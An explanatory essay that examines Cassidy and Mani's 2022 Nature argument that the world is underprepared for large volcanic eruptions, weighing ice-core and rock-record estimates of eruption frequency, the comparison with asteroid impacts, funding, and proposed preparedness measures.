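# Cassidy and Mani's argument that the world is underprepared for huge volcanic eruptions

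## What did Cassidy and Mani argue?

In August 2022 the volcanologist Michael Cassidy and the risk researcher Lara Mani argued in *Huge volcanic eruptions*, a three-page article in Nature, that the world has prepared far too little for very large eruptions. They wrote, in a sentence quoted by ScienceAlert, that over the next century such eruptions are "hundreds of times more likely" than asteroid and comet collisions combined. Governments fund agencies that look for asteroids and test ways to deflect them, but nobody runs a comparable programme for volcanoes. Cassidy works at the University of Birmingham, and Mani at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to civilisation and human survival.

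Cassidy and Mani's argument was prompted by the eruption of Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai, an undersea volcano in Tonga, on 15 January 2022. The eruption threw gas and ash 58 kilometres into the air, raised tsunamis nearly 20 metres high and split an uninhabited island in two. Four people died. Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, calls it the biggest atmospheric explosion that instruments have ever recorded. But it lasted only 11 hours, and it threw out 10 to 100 times less material than the eruptions that worry Cassidy and Mani. They called it the "volcanic equivalent of a 'near miss' asteroid" and argued that the shock could have been global if the eruption had gone on longer, released more ash and gas, or struck somewhere full of critical infrastructure, such as the Mediterranean.

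*Huge volcanic eruptions* is a comment piece, listed under "Comment/debate" in the University of Birmingham's catalogue, and reports no new measurements. Its estimate of how often large eruptions happen comes from an ice-core study, Lin, Svensson and colleagues' *Magnitude, frequency and climate forcing of global volcanism during the last glacial* (2022). In an interview with Lauren Leffer for the technology site Gizmodo, *Humanity Is 'Woefully Unprepared' for a Major Volcanic Eruption*, Cassidy said the idea came out of the Covid-19 lockdowns, when it seemed doubtful that volcanology would cope with a disaster on that scale. Mani had been reading worst-case scenarios about volcanoes and found that philosophers had written them. When the two later introduced their charity, the Global Volcano Risk Alliance, they described the article as "a call to action for policymakers". The article is therefore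 advocacy based on other people's data, and the two need to be checked separately.

### How big, and how cold

Volcanologists grade explosive eruptions by magnitude (M), which depends on the mass of material that comes out. The website Australia: The Land Where Time Began, in *Super Eruptions and Super Volcanoes (Megacalderas)*, gives the formula, which it credits to a 2000 work by Pyle:

M = log₁₀(erupted mass in kilograms) − 7

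Each whole step therefore means ten times the mass. A magnitude-7 eruption ejects 10¹⁴ kilograms, or 100 billion tonnes. A magnitude-8 eruption ejects 1,000 billion tonnes, and volcanologists call eruptions of that size or larger super-eruptions. Cassidy told Leffer that a magnitude-7 eruption produces enough ash to cover the United Kingdom to a depth of 40 centimetres, while a magnitude-8 eruption produces enough to cover the United States to about 10 centimetres. An older scale, the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI), sorts eruptions into whole numbers mainly by volume. It roughly matches magnitude, and many writers use the two interchangeably.

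The most recent magnitude-7 eruption was at Mount Tambora in Indonesia in 1815. Taupo in New Zealand produced a super-eruption about 26,000 years ago. Toba, on Sumatra, erupted about 74,000 years ago and ejected around 8 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of material or more, which corresponds to a magnitude of about 8.9 under the formula. Cassidy and Mani use "large-magnitude" to mean magnitude 7 and above. Super-eruptions are a small part of that class.

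A distant eruption can affect the whole world because of the sulphur it releases. Sparks and Self (2005) describe the process in *Super-eruptions*, a report for a working group of the Geological Society of London. Ash drops out of the upper atmosphere within weeks or months, but sulphur dioxide reacts with water there to form tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, known as sulphate aerosol, which stay up for two or three years. The droplets reflect sunlight back to space and absorb heat, so the upper air warms while the surface cools. After Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, satellites tracked the aerosol as it circled the globe in three weeks. Tambora lowered global temperatures by about 1°C on average. Crops failed across much of the world in 1816, the "year without a summer", and famine, epidemics and violent unrest followed. An estimated 100,000 people died near the volcano.

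How much an eruption cools the climate is only loosely related to the mass it erupts. Laki, an Icelandic lava eruption of 1783, rates only 4 on the VEI. But according to a table in Rampino's *Supereruptions as a Threat to Civilizations on Earth-like Planets* (2002), it put about as much aerosol into the stratosphere as Tambora did, and may have cooled the northern hemisphere by about as much. Tonga cooled the climate less than its size would suggest because, according to Cassidy, seawater removed much of its sulphur. Rampino estimates that Toba cooled the globe by 3 to 5°C for several years, but the Geological Society of London report warns that nobody can extrapolate with much confidence from eruptions like Pinatubo to ones hundreds of times larger.

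Cassidy and Mani's best-known number, a 1 in 6 chance this century, is the chance of a huge eruption, while the philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 10,000 for supervolcanoes is the chance of an existential catastrophe. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. A global catastrophe, by contrast, does very great harm across the world, whether or not people recover. A volcanic famine that killed tens of millions would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if societies rebuilt afterwards.

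### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the case runs like this:

1. Over the next century, an eruption of magnitude 7 or above is hundreds of times likelier than an asteroid or comet impact.
2. The effects on the climate would be comparable.
3. Asteroid defence has several agencies and hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The global effects of large eruptions have no coordinated action and no large-scale investment.
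4. Useful measures against eruptions exist, or research could produce them.
5. So governments and international bodies should prepare much more than they do.

Geologists can test the claim about likelihood against rocks and ice. The claim needs to specify the asteroid's size, since small asteroids arrive far more often than big ones. In the University of Birmingham's press release for the article, *Risk of volcano catastrophe ‘a roll of the dice’, say experts*, Mani's comparison is with an asteroid one kilometre wide. The claim about climate is also empirical, but it relies on models and historical traces because instruments have never recorded either kind of event. Budgets and agencies are a matter of record. Whether several of the proposed measures would work is still an open empirical question.

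The conclusion is a judgement that depends not only on the numbers but also on a principle, roughly that public money should go where it removes the most expected harm. Someone could accept all the factual claims and still hesitate over the conclusion, because a spacecraft can push an asteroid but nobody can stop an eruption. When Leffer asked how to stop one, Cassidy answered, "At the moment, we can't." The argument therefore depends heavily on step 4.

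Cassidy and Mani also give reasons to expect that a second Tambora would do more damage than the first. The world has eight times as many people as in 1815 and trades far more, though sources disagree widely on how much. The University of Birmingham says trade has grown over fortyfold, while Eos says a thousandfold. Some of that trade passes through narrow routes close to active volcanoes, such as the Strait of Malacca. Climate change may make matters worse. Courthouse News quotes Cassidy and Mani as saying that, because of changes in ocean and atmospheric circulation, a large tropical eruption could cause "60% more cooling in the next century compared with today".

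Cassidy grants that some things have improved since 1815. Better health care and monitoring have made societies far more resilient to small eruptions than they were even 50 years ago. But he worries that this progress does not extend to eruptions of a size that no living person has experienced.

### What they want done

Cassidy and Mani first call for researchers to identify the dangerous volcanoes. Ice cores preserve sulphur from eruptions but do not show which volcano it came from. Of 97 large eruptions over the last 60,000 years, volcanologists can trace only a handful to a particular volcano. The other volcanoes could be dormant, unmonitored and close to large populations. Cassidy and Mani recommend more research on historical records and on cores from ice, seabeds and lakes, especially in neglected regions such as Southeast Asia. They also recommend mapping where volcanic hazards overlap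 with trade routes, farming and energy supply.

Cassidy and Mani also argue for better monitoring. Only 27 per cent of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer nearby, and only a third of that data has reached the global database of volcanic unrest. When Tonga erupted, the closest seismometer was about 700 kilometres away in Fiji. Volcanologists have asked for a dedicated satellite for more than twenty years, and Mani said they sometimes rely on private companies' generosity for quick images. An infrared satellite could detect heat before an eruption and measure the plume during one. Cassidy acknowledges that although monitoring can usually show that a volcano will erupt, and sometimes when, it is poor at showing how large or explosive the eruption will be. He told Leffer that exact prediction, which he likened to asking a doctor when you will next sneeze, may never be possible.

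Preparedness covers what people do with a warning. One model is St Vincent in the Caribbean, where the Volcano Ready Communities programme spent several years teaching residents which hazards to expect and where to go. Cassidy and Mani would add "nowcasting", which means forecasting an eruption's impact while it is still under way. Satellites would measure the plume, and people downwind would get phone messages about how much ash to expect, whether to clear it from their roofs to prevent collapse, and which valleys to leave before mudflows fill them. Globally, Cassidy wants governments to agree in advance not to ban food exports during a volcanic winter, and to plan other trade routes once a dangerous volcano shows signs of unrest.

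The last proposal is research into what they call volcano geoengineering, which has two parts. One would counteract the cooling after an eruption, by speeding up the removal of sulphate aerosol or by releasing short-lived warming agents for the few years that the cooling lasts. Cassidy told Courthouse News that this might have "collateral negative impacts" and would need much research before anyone came close to trying it. The other part would act on the volcano itself. Crews drilling for geothermal energy have several times hit magma by accident with little damage, and in 2022 researchers planned to drill into a magma pocket on purpose at Krafla in Iceland. The distant hope is to learn whether fracturing the rock around a magma body could let gas escape and make an eruption less explosive. *Huge volcanic eruptions* says that this "might seem inconceivable", but that asteroid deflection did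 too until NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016. In 2005, the Geological Society of London report had said that even science fiction had no credible way to avert a super-eruption.

### Magnitude 7 or super-eruptions?

Readers disagreed almost at once about which eruptions the article was about. Future Matters, a newsletter about longtermism (the view that the long-term future deserves great moral weight), summarised it as a warning about "supervolcanic eruptions". The newsletter called these much more likely than asteroid impacts but still improbable in absolute terms, at roughly one every 14,000 years. A commenter named Haydn objected that the article was about magnitude 7 eruptions, with a 1 in 6 chance of one this century. One of the newsletter's editors answered that "magnitude 7 or greater" includes magnitude 8, and that the 14,000-year figure came from the article.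 Haydn still disagreed, pointing out that the article's main historical case was Tambora and that its estimate of yearly economic losses used the recurrence rate for magnitude 7.

The editor was right about the definition and Haydn about the emphasis, which matters more because nearly all of the probability lies below magnitude 8. Eruptions of at least magnitude 8 happen on average once every 14,000 years, which gives a chance of about 1 in 140 per century, roughly 23 times smaller than 1 in 6. Readers who think the article is about super-eruptions will therefore consider its subject much less likely than Cassidy and Mani do, while those who apply the 1 in 6 to a disaster on Toba's scale will be far too frightened.

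Haydn also made a mistake when warning against writing off super-eruptions as "a teeny 1/14,000 chance". That is the chance per year, so comparing it with a 1 in 6 chance per century makes the gap look a hundred times wider than it is.

The confusion is understandable, because ScienceAlert also presented the article as a case for preparing for a "super-eruption", and Cassidy had used the word in the title of a post about Tonga six months earlier. In interviews, he distinguished magnitude-7 eruptions from super-eruptions. He told Nautilus that the 1257 eruption of Rinjani, in Indonesia, which was magnitude 7 and which he blames for famine across the world, "wasn't even a super eruption". He put the chance of a super-eruption this century at about 1 in 170.

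The same distinction separates Cassidy and Mani from earlier scientists who compared volcanoes with asteroids. Rampino estimated in 2002 that super-eruptions happen about every 50,000 years, twice as often as impacts by objects a kilometre or more across, which would have similar effects on the climate. The Geological Society of London report estimated that a medium-sized super-eruption is five to ten times more likely than a comparable impact, and a large one four to five times more likely. Papale and Marzocchi (2019), in *Volcanic threats to global society*, put the yearly chance of a super-eruption at ten times that of a collision with a large celestial body. These ratios are all far below Cassidy and Mani's "hundreds", mostly because Cassidy and Mani include eruptions of magnitude 7. Yet they still compare these eruptions with kilometre-wide asteroids, which Rampino had matched with an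 eruption like Toba.

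## How likely is a magnitude-7 eruption this century?

Cassidy and Mani's 1-in-6 estimate is based on a count of sulphur layers in polar ice. When a large eruption puts sulphur into the upper atmosphere, some of it falls on Greenland and Antarctica as sulphate, and new snow buries it. Lin and colleagues looked for layers laid down between 60,000 and 9,000 years ago in three ice cores from Greenland and three from Antarctica.

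### Reading eruptions from ice

Ice contains some sulphate even without eruptions, because sea spray, dust and marine life supply it. Lin and colleagues estimated this background with a running median over 50 to 180 years. They treated a spike as volcanic only if it rose above the background by more than three times the usual scatter. They then added up the extra sulphate across each spike to get the amount that fell per square kilometre.

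The old layers needed a correction, because an ice sheet spreads under its own weight and its layers grow thinner with age. In Greenland, a layer from 60,000 years ago has lost about 90 per cent of its thickness, so the sulphate measured in it has to be multiplied by ten. In one of the Antarctic cores the loss approaches 95 per cent and the multiplier is twenty. Lin and colleagues took these factors from models of ice flow, so any error in the models affects the estimated size of the eruption. They put the total uncertainty for a single deposit at up to 26 per cent in four of the cores and 40 per cent in the other two.

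This procedure identified 1,113 eruptions in Greenland's ice and 737 in Antarctica's. Many of them were probably regional, since a modest eruption in Iceland can leave a large sulphate spike in nearby Greenland. To find the global ones, Lin and colleagues looked for eruptions that had left sulphate at both poles. Ash seldom reaches both, so researchers match the cores by counting annual layers and looking for the same sequence of spikes at the same intervals. Lin and colleagues found 85 matches. The sections of the cores from 24,500 to 16,500 years ago are so hard to line up that the list has no eruptions from that period, which leaves an effective record of 43,000 years.

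Lin and colleagues then estimated how strongly each of the 85 had cooled the climate. This depends partly on the volcano's location, which is unknown for most of them, so they trained a statistical classifier on 21 eruptions from known volcanoes. It placed 50 of the 85 north of 40°N. They estimated that 69 eruptions had a stronger effect than Tambora. Dividing 69 by 43,000 years gives 1.60 eruptions per thousand years, or one every 625 years, which is the return period Cassidy and Mani use for magnitude 7.

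### From 625 years to 1 in 6

If eruptions happen at random around a steady average rate, the chance of at least one in a century is

P = 1 − exp(−100/R)

where R is the return period in years. The exponential term is the chance that a hundred years pass without any. For R = 625 the formula gives 14.8 per cent, or about 1 in 7. A return period is only an average, so the two centuries since Tambora do not make another such eruption overdue.

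The assumption of a steady rate has good support. Wolff, Burke and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years*, counted sulphate spikes in a single ice core from Dome C in East Antarctica. The running total climbs in nearly a straight line for 200,000 years, and the count per millennium varies about as much as it would by chance.

Cassidy and Mani seem to have reached 1 in 6 by adding the rate for magnitude 8, one eruption in 15,000 years, to the rate for magnitude 7. The sum is 1 in 600 per year, or 1 in 6 per century. Strictly, this is the expected number of eruptions in a century, and the chance of at least one is slightly lower, at 15.4 per cent. The addition also counts a few eruptions twice, because the 69 that exceeded Tambora already include those of magnitude 8. Both errors raise the figure only slightly, so 1 in 6 is still a fair rounding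 of the ice data.

Chance adds more uncertainty than measurement error does. Even with perfect measurements, the count of 69 could easily have been somewhat higher or lower, and a standard 95 per cent interval that allows for this runs from about 12 to 18 per cent per century. For super-eruptions the count is only three: the Taupo eruption that sets the threshold and two from unknown volcanoes. Lin and colleagues discarded a fourth, from Iceland, because its closeness to Greenland had probably made it look larger than it was. Three in 43,000 years is about one every 14,000 years, but with so few events the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 5,000 to 70,000 years.

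### What the rocks give

Geologists can also count eruptions from the ash and rock they leave behind. Lin and colleagues found 5.3 times as many Tambora-sized eruptions in the ice as in databases of these deposits. A more careful treatment of the rock record shows that most of that gap comes from eruptions missing from the databases.

Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, started from 1,379 eruptions of the past 100,000 years and dealt with two faults in the data, one of which was rounding. Recorded magnitudes cluster at whole numbers, so an eruption of magnitude 6.6 may well be recorded as a 7. Rougier and colleagues therefore grouped eruptions into bins centred on whole numbers, such as 6.5 to 7.5, so that most rounded values would stay in the right bin.

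The other fault was that the record is missing old eruptions because erosion and later deposits have hidden them. If eruptions occur at a steady rate, their running total should follow a straight line, so a bend shows where the record becomes incomplete. For eruptions below magnitude 7.5, Rougier and colleagues judged by eye how far back the record was complete for each size and dropped everything older, which left mostly the last 2,000 years. For larger eruptions, they kept the full 100,000 years but allowed for gaps. The database has only four eruptions between magnitudes 7.5 and 8.5, and they suspect that about eight more are undiscovered, or fewer if some have been recorded in the next lower magnitude range.

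They then fitted a smooth curve relating size to frequency. It gives a return period of 1,200 years for eruptions of magnitude 7 or above (95 per cent interval: 680 to 2,100 years). The chance per century is therefore about 8 per cent (range: 5 to 14 per cent), roughly half the ice-core estimate. For magnitude 8 the return period is 17,000 years, which explains Cassidy's figure of 1 in 170 for a super-eruption this century.

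The magnitude-7 estimate depends on how researchers handle rounding. In 2017, Sheldrake and Caricchi used the same version of the database but started their bins at whole numbers, and got a return period of about 420 years, according to Rougier and colleagues. That is a 21 per cent chance per century. Rougier and colleagues suspect that these bins included too many smaller eruptions whose magnitudes had been rounded up. This seems right, but they say they need to understand better how volcanologists round.

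### Other counts from ice

In *Comprehensive Record of Volcanic Eruptions in the Holocene (11,000 years)*, Cole-Dai, Ferris and colleagues (2021) found 426 eruptions in one well-dated ice core from West Antarctica, with no trend over time. Lin and colleagues report that eruptions larger than Tambora appear in that core about once per millennium.

Sigl, Toohey and colleagues (2022), in *Volcanic stratospheric sulfur injections and aerosol optical depth during the Holocene*, combined ice cores from both poles covering the past 11,500 years. Sigl has said that 26 eruptions in that time released more sulphur than Tambora, an average of one every 440 years.

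Wolff and colleagues treat a deposit of more than 50 milligrams per square metre at Dome C as a sign of a magnitude-7 eruption, because Tambora left 53. They give a rate of 0.78 such deposits per thousand years. Their abstract lists only 75 in 200,000 years, about half that rate. That count cannot be right, because they also report 76 deposits larger than the one Rinjani left in 1257, which was itself well over the threshold.

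| Size | Evidence | Return period (years) | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 7 or Tambora-like sulphur | Ice, both poles (Sigl and colleagues) | about 440 | 20% |
| | Ice, both poles (Lin and colleagues) | 625 | 15% |
| | Ice, Antarctica (Cole-Dai and colleagues) | about 1,000 | 10% |
| | Rock (Rougier and colleagues) | 1,200 (680–2,100) | 8% (5–14%) |
| | Ice, Antarctica (Wolff and colleagues) | about 1,300 | 7.5% |
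| Magnitude 8 or Taupo-like sulphur | Ice, both poles (Lin and colleagues) | about 14,000 | 0.7% |
| | Rock (Rougier and colleagues) | 17,000 (5,200–48,000) | 0.6% (0.2–1.9%) |

The two highest estimates for magnitude 7 are the two that use Greenland ice cores, partly because Antarctic cores miss some northern eruptions. But Wolff and colleagues estimate that Antarctic cores record around 80 per cent of the eruptions with the greatest effect on the atmosphere, so the missing ones cannot account for a twofold difference. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from northern eruptions in the Greenland cores that were rich in sulphur but not especially large.

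### Sulphur is not mass

The main weakness in the 1-in-6 estimate is that magnitude measures how much material comes out of a volcano, while ice records how much sulphur reaches the poles. When Lin's draft went out for open review, the climate scientist Alan Robock objected that "VEI is not an index of sulfur emission" and asked why anyone would use the index to discuss effects on climate. The draft abstract had compared the ice record with VEI-7 and VEI-8 eruptions. Lin and colleagues dropped the comparison from the published abstract but kept it in the body of the paper, arguing that bigger eruptions tend to emit more sulphur.

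Larger eruptions tend to release more sulphur, but the relationship is loose. Wolff and colleagues list Tambora and Rinjani at the same magnitude, 7.0, yet Rinjani released about twice as much sulphur dioxide. Rougier and colleagues record Toba at magnitude 9.1, meaning it erupted more than 100 times as much mass as Tambora, but the largest sulphate deposit in the Dome C ice core that could be Toba's ranks sixteenth in 200,000 years.

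A smaller eruption can also leave a large amount of sulphur in the ice. An eruption of Katla, in Iceland, about 12,000 years ago ranks 36th on Lin and colleagues' list, well above Tambora. Yet geologists know of no eruption above magnitude 7 in the past 2.6 million years from any volcano north of 60°N, where Katla lies. Lin and colleagues warn that some of Katla's sulphur may have drifted to Greenland through the lower atmosphere, without reaching the heights where it could cool the globe. So at least one of the 69 eruptions was probably not a magnitude-7 eruption, and its effect on the climate may have been smaller than one would estimate from the ice.

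Cassidy and Mani know that the ice does not measure magnitude, but they prefer it because sulphur cools the climate, and a sulphur-rich eruption can harm harvests as much as a much larger one. That is a good reason to use the ice when warning about global cooling, but not when estimating the risk of damage that depends on the mass erupted, such as thick ash over farmland or the burial of nearby towns. The 1 in 6 is best read as the chance of a sulphur release at least as large as Tambora's. The 8 per cent from the rocks is the better estimate for an eruption that ejects 100 billion tonnes.

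Tracing more of the sulphur to particular volcanoes would improve the data, because geologists could then measure those volcanoes' deposits. That work is slow even for recent centuries. In *New ice core insights into the sources and sulfur emission*, Innes, Hutchison and colleagues (2026) are still trying to identify the eruptions behind large sulphur deposits from the 680s CE. Mattin (2026) compared nine Antarctic cores to see how unevenly they preserve the signal of the Taupo super-eruption, on which Lin and colleagues' magnitude-8 rate depends. Neither study gives a new rate for magnitude 7, and no revised figures seem to have replaced those in the table.

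### Eruptions at the end of the ice age

Lin and colleagues' record ends 9,000 years ago and includes the melting of the great northern ice sheets. Removing thick ice lowers the pressure on the rock beneath, which helps the mantle to melt and magma to rise. If this made eruptions more common, a rate calculated from that period would be too high for today.

Greenland's ice records eruptions as 34 per cent more frequent between 16,000 and 9,000 years ago than in the last 2,000 years, with the greatest increase among large eruptions. Sigl and colleagues also find 16 per cent more eruptions and 86 per cent more sulphur between 9500 and 7000 BCE than in the past 2,500 years. But the Antarctic cores that Lin and colleagues used show no such rise, and in Wolff and colleagues' much longer record, eruptions were, if anything, rarer than usual during both of the thaws that ended the last two ice ages.

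Geography probably explains the difference. The volcanoes capable of the largest explosive eruptions are mostly at low and middle latitudes, where there was little or no ice to remove. The extra eruptions in Greenland's record came largely from Iceland, which had a lot of ice.

A higher eruption rate during the thaw would have only a small effect on the 1 in 6 estimate, because the thaw takes up 7,000 of the 43,000 years. If Tambora-sized eruptions were twice as common then as at other times, the rate for the remaining years would fall from 1.60 to 1.38 per thousand years, and the chance per century from about 15 to 13 per cent.

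Glaciers are melting again, and Sigl and colleagues suggest that volcanic activity could increase in the regions that lose them. Based on the evidence from Dome C, the increase would occur in places like Iceland and consist mainly of eruptions below magnitude 7.

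## Does the comparison with asteroids show that preparation is too small?

An asteroid at least one kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 640,000 years, according to *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of the objects whose orbits bring them near the Earth. The modellers estimated that there are about 830 objects of this size, after correcting for the many that telescope surveys miss, and combined that number with the chance that any one of them hits the Earth in a given period. Magnitude 7 eruptions are about 1,000 times as frequent as these impacts if their return period is 625 years, and about 530 times as frequent if it is 1,200 years, the figure from the rock record. "Hundreds of times more likely" is therefore correct for an asteroid a kilometre wide, and if anything an understatement.

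Cassidy and Mani's source for asteroids seems to be *The size distribution of Near Earth Objects larger than 10 meters* (Trilling, Valdes and colleagues, 2017), which counts asteroids rather than impacts. Its figure of about 1,000 objects larger than a kilometre comes from earlier surveys. That would mean an impact roughly every 530,000 years, which hardly changes the ratio.

### Which asteroid?

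The ratio is lower for smaller asteroids, and the smallest hit Earth more often than huge eruptions occur. *NEOMOD 3* estimates that a ten-metre asteroid hits every 40 years, while observed fireballs suggest one about every 10 years. Asteroids of 140 metres or more, 90 per cent of which NASA wants to find, hit about every 20,000 years. Those about 500 metres wide hit every 100,000 to 200,000 years, according to the IBS Center for Climate Physics' *Scientists simulate asteroid collision effects on climate and plants*. The table shows how many times more likely an eruption is than each kind of impact.

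| Asteroid | Magnitude 7+, ice (625 years) | Magnitude 7+, rock (1,200 years) | Magnitude 8+, rock (17,000 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km or more | 1,000 | 530 | 38 |
| About 500 m | 160–320 | 80–170 | 6–12 |
| 140 m or more | 32 | 17 | 1.2 |

For super-eruptions the ratio falls to about 38, though it could be anywhere from 13 to 120 because the rock record is uncertain. That is still far above the factor of two that Rampino gave in 2002, because the estimated rate of super-eruptions has since roughly tripled and the estimated rate of kilometre-wide impacts has fallen to about a sixth of what it was.

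These are long-run averages that don't account for what astronomers have learned about particular asteroids. Once astronomers have tracked an asteroid and ruled out a collision this century, it no longer counts towards this century's risk. Nobody can rule out an eruption in the same way, so the ratios for this century are higher than those in the table.

### Comparing the cooling

The claim that the two would have similar effects on the climate is harder to defend for magnitude 7.

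Estimates of Tambora's cooling differ partly because they cover different areas or seasons. *Healthcare Settings and Infection Prevention*, a paper on the typhus epidemic that followed the eruption, gives 0.4 to 0.7°C for the whole globe, while the University of Birmingham gives 1°C. Land cools more than sea, and *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* gives 1.9°C for land alone. *Climatic and societal impacts of a “forgotten” cluster of volcanic eruptions* uses tree rings to show that northern summers were about 1.2°C colder than usual after both Tambora and the 1257 eruption of Rinjani, which many researchers call Samalas.

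Temperatures in single regions vary much more. According to *Tropical volcanoes synchronize eastern Canada with Northern Hemisphere millennial temperature variability*, the summer of 1816 in eastern Canada was 4.5°C colder than the twentieth-century average, but the summer of 1258 was only 0.8°C colder. Yet the summer of 1258 followed the eruption of Samalas, which released more gas into the stratosphere than any other eruption in the past 2,000 years, according to Vidal, Métrich and colleagues (2016) in *The 1257 Samalas eruption (Lombok, Indonesia)*.

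Climate models do not settle this question. *Volcano–climate interactions* (Zanchettin, Modali and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which several models simulated the Tambora eruption with the same 60 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. The models differed by up to a factor of two in how much light the resulting aerosol blocked, mainly because they produced droplets of different sizes.

For asteroids there are only simulations. Dai and Timmermann (2025), in *Climatic and ecological responses to Bennu-type asteroid collisions*, modelled an impact on land by an asteroid about 500 metres wide, the size of Bennu, which has a 1 in 2,700 chance of hitting the Earth in 2182. They added between 100 and 400 million tonnes of dust to the upper atmosphere and ran the model for four years. Global temperature fell by 1.6°C with the least dust and by 4.0°C, close to one estimate for Toba, with the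 most. In the dustiest run, rainfall fell by up to 15 per cent and plant growth on land by up to 36 per cent. Most of the dust settled within two years, about as long as volcanic aerosol lasts.

Even the least dusty of Dai and Timmermann's simulations therefore cooled the world more than Tambora did, and a kilometre-wide asteroid has eight times Bennu's volume. The gap is somewhat smaller than it looks, because the simulated figures are monthly peaks, while those for Tambora are mostly averages over a season or a year. Cassidy also thinks a magnitude-7 eruption could cool the globe by as much as 2 to 3°C. But the simulations included only dust, and soot from fires could make the effects of an impact worse. A kilometre-wide asteroid seems closer in its effects to a super-eruption than to Tambora.

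A fair comparison for Tambora would be an asteroid smaller than 500 metres. Even if a 140-metre asteroid could cool the world as much as Tambora did, which is doubtful, a magnitude-7 eruption would still be 17 to 32 times more likely. So "hundreds" of times may be too high for events with equal effects on the climate, but eruptions are still a much more likely cause of sudden global cooling than asteroids.

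### Small eruptions in bad places

An eruption can also do global harm without cooling the climate. A year before the Nature article, Mani, Tzachor and Cole argued that moderate eruptions near vital infrastructure deserve more attention than giant ones. The University of Cambridge's press release, *Minor volcanic eruptions could 'cascade' into global catastrophe, experts argue* (2021), lists seven "pinch points" where volcanoes stand close to trade routes, undersea cables or important industries. An eruption in Taiwan could stop computer chip production. A tsunami in the Mediterranean could break cables and close the Suez Canal. About 40 per cent of world trade passes through the Strait of Malacca, beside the volcanoes of Sumatra and Java.

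Two eruptions show how much location matters. The magnitude-4 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland closed European airspace in 2010 and cost the world economy about $5 billion. Pinatubo's eruption was roughly 100 times larger, but it was far from such infrastructure and would have cost only about $740 million in 2021.

This argument strengthens the case for preparing for volcanic eruptions but weakens the case for concentrating on those of magnitude 7. Mani said in 2021 that calculations were "too skewed towards giant explosions". Her view is compatible with a focus on magnitude 7 if the same measures help with both smaller and larger eruptions, as backup cables and better monitoring would. But satellites and observatories have to monitor particular volcanoes, and the best ones to monitor for a blocked strait may not be the best for a volcanic winter.

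### What the budgets show

NASA's asteroid deflection test, launched in 2021, cost $300 million alone, and there is nothing like it for volcanoes, according to Eos' *People need to think bigger about volcanic catastrophes*. Cassidy told the magazine that volcanoes get "next to nothing".

The comparison with asteroids makes overall spending on volcanoes look too small. The US Geological Survey's volcano programme alone costs tens of millions of dollars a year, and countries such as Japan, Italy and Indonesia pay for their own observatories. The asteroid deflection test was a single mission, so its cost is not a yearly figure. Volcano budgets also leave out weather satellites, disaster relief and grain reserves, which would all matter after a large eruption.

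Cassidy and Mani have a stronger case when they say that hardly anyone pays for preparing for the global effects. National observatories exist mainly to protect people nearby, and their quality depends on the country's wealth. Cassidy told Leffer that only about half of Indonesia's volcanoes have proper monitoring.

Still, a gap in funding does not prove that volcanoes get too little. It could equally mean that asteroids get too much. Cassidy has praised a calculation that scales volcano funding to planetary defence funding according to the relative odds. For magnitude 7, that rule would turn an asteroid budget of $300 million a year into $300 billion for volcanoes, which nobody proposes. What matters is how much harm the next dollar prevents:

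benefit of an extra dollar = expected harm × share of that harm the dollar removes

The expected harm from eruptions is probably larger than from asteroids, though less clearly than the ratio of 1,000 suggests. Sparks, in *Supervolcanic eruption*, puts Tambora's death toll at about 70,000, and *The amplifying influence of increased ocean stratification* puts it at 105,000. If an eruption today killed the same share of a population eight times larger, it would kill up to about 800,000 people. A kilometre-wide asteroid would then have to kill around 800 million people to cause as many deaths per century on average, or about 430 million if eruptions are as frequent as the rock record suggests. An impact that ruined harvests worldwide might kill that many.

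A dollar spent on asteroids removes a larger share of the harm than a dollar spent on volcanoes, because deflection could prevent an impact altogether. But the first measures in a neglected field are often the cheapest and most useful, so the case for spending more on volcanoes depends on what particular measures would achieve.

### A billion dollars a year

Cassidy and Mani do offer an economic estimate. They put the losses from a large eruption in the "multi-trillions", comparable to those of the Covid-19 pandemic, and say that this equates to "more than US$1 billion per year". The calculation is

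expected annual loss = average loss per eruption ÷ return period

A loss of $625 billion every 625 years averages $1 billion a year, so $1 billion a year is low for losses of several trillion dollars. A $3 trillion loss every 625 years would average about $5 billion a year, or $2.5 billion using the return period from the rock record.

The weak point of the comparison is its estimate of the loss. Cassidy told Leffer that even a magnitude-6 eruption can cause about $7 trillion of damage. This figure probably comes from a scenario, reported in a University of Cambridge press release, in which Mount Rainier erupts near Seattle and causes losses of more than $7 trillion over five years. Pinatubo was also a magnitude-6 eruption, but its cost was almost 10,000 times smaller. The formula uses the average loss over all eruptions of a given size, including those in remote places, which can't be estimated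 from one bad scenario near a rich city. For magnitude-7 eruptions, an average in the trillions is plausible because they would do more damage through the climate than magnitude-6 eruptions wherever they happened, but nobody has shown that the average is that high.

Cassidy told Leffer that it would be worth spending several tens of millions of dollars a year to reduce a loss of a billion. That is true only if the spending prevents enough of the loss. A programme costing $30 million a year would have to prevent 3 per cent of the expected loss to pay for itself. That is a small share, and some of the proposed measures could plausibly prevent that much.

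### Would the measures work?

Monitoring would mostly save people near the volcano. Nobody has monitored a volcano before a magnitude-7 eruption, but Cassidy thinks that a dense network of ground sensors, combined with satellites, could give days or weeks of warning. Einat Lev, a volcanologist at Columbia University who was not involved in the article, told Eos that a dedicated satellite would be a "game changer", because some volcanoes change over decades and others over weeks. Evacuation could prevent deaths on the scale of those near Tambora. It would not reduce the cooling, but a few weeks' notice would let governments start moving food and rerouting ships.

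The most promising measures against famine far from the volcano are food stockpiles and foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms, insects and bacteria, both of which Sparks recommends. These would also help after a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, so their value does not depend on an accurate estimate of the eruption rate. They would need planning beforehand. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production*, for example, concludes that New Zealand does not currently grow enough frost-resistant crops to feed its population after a nuclear war.

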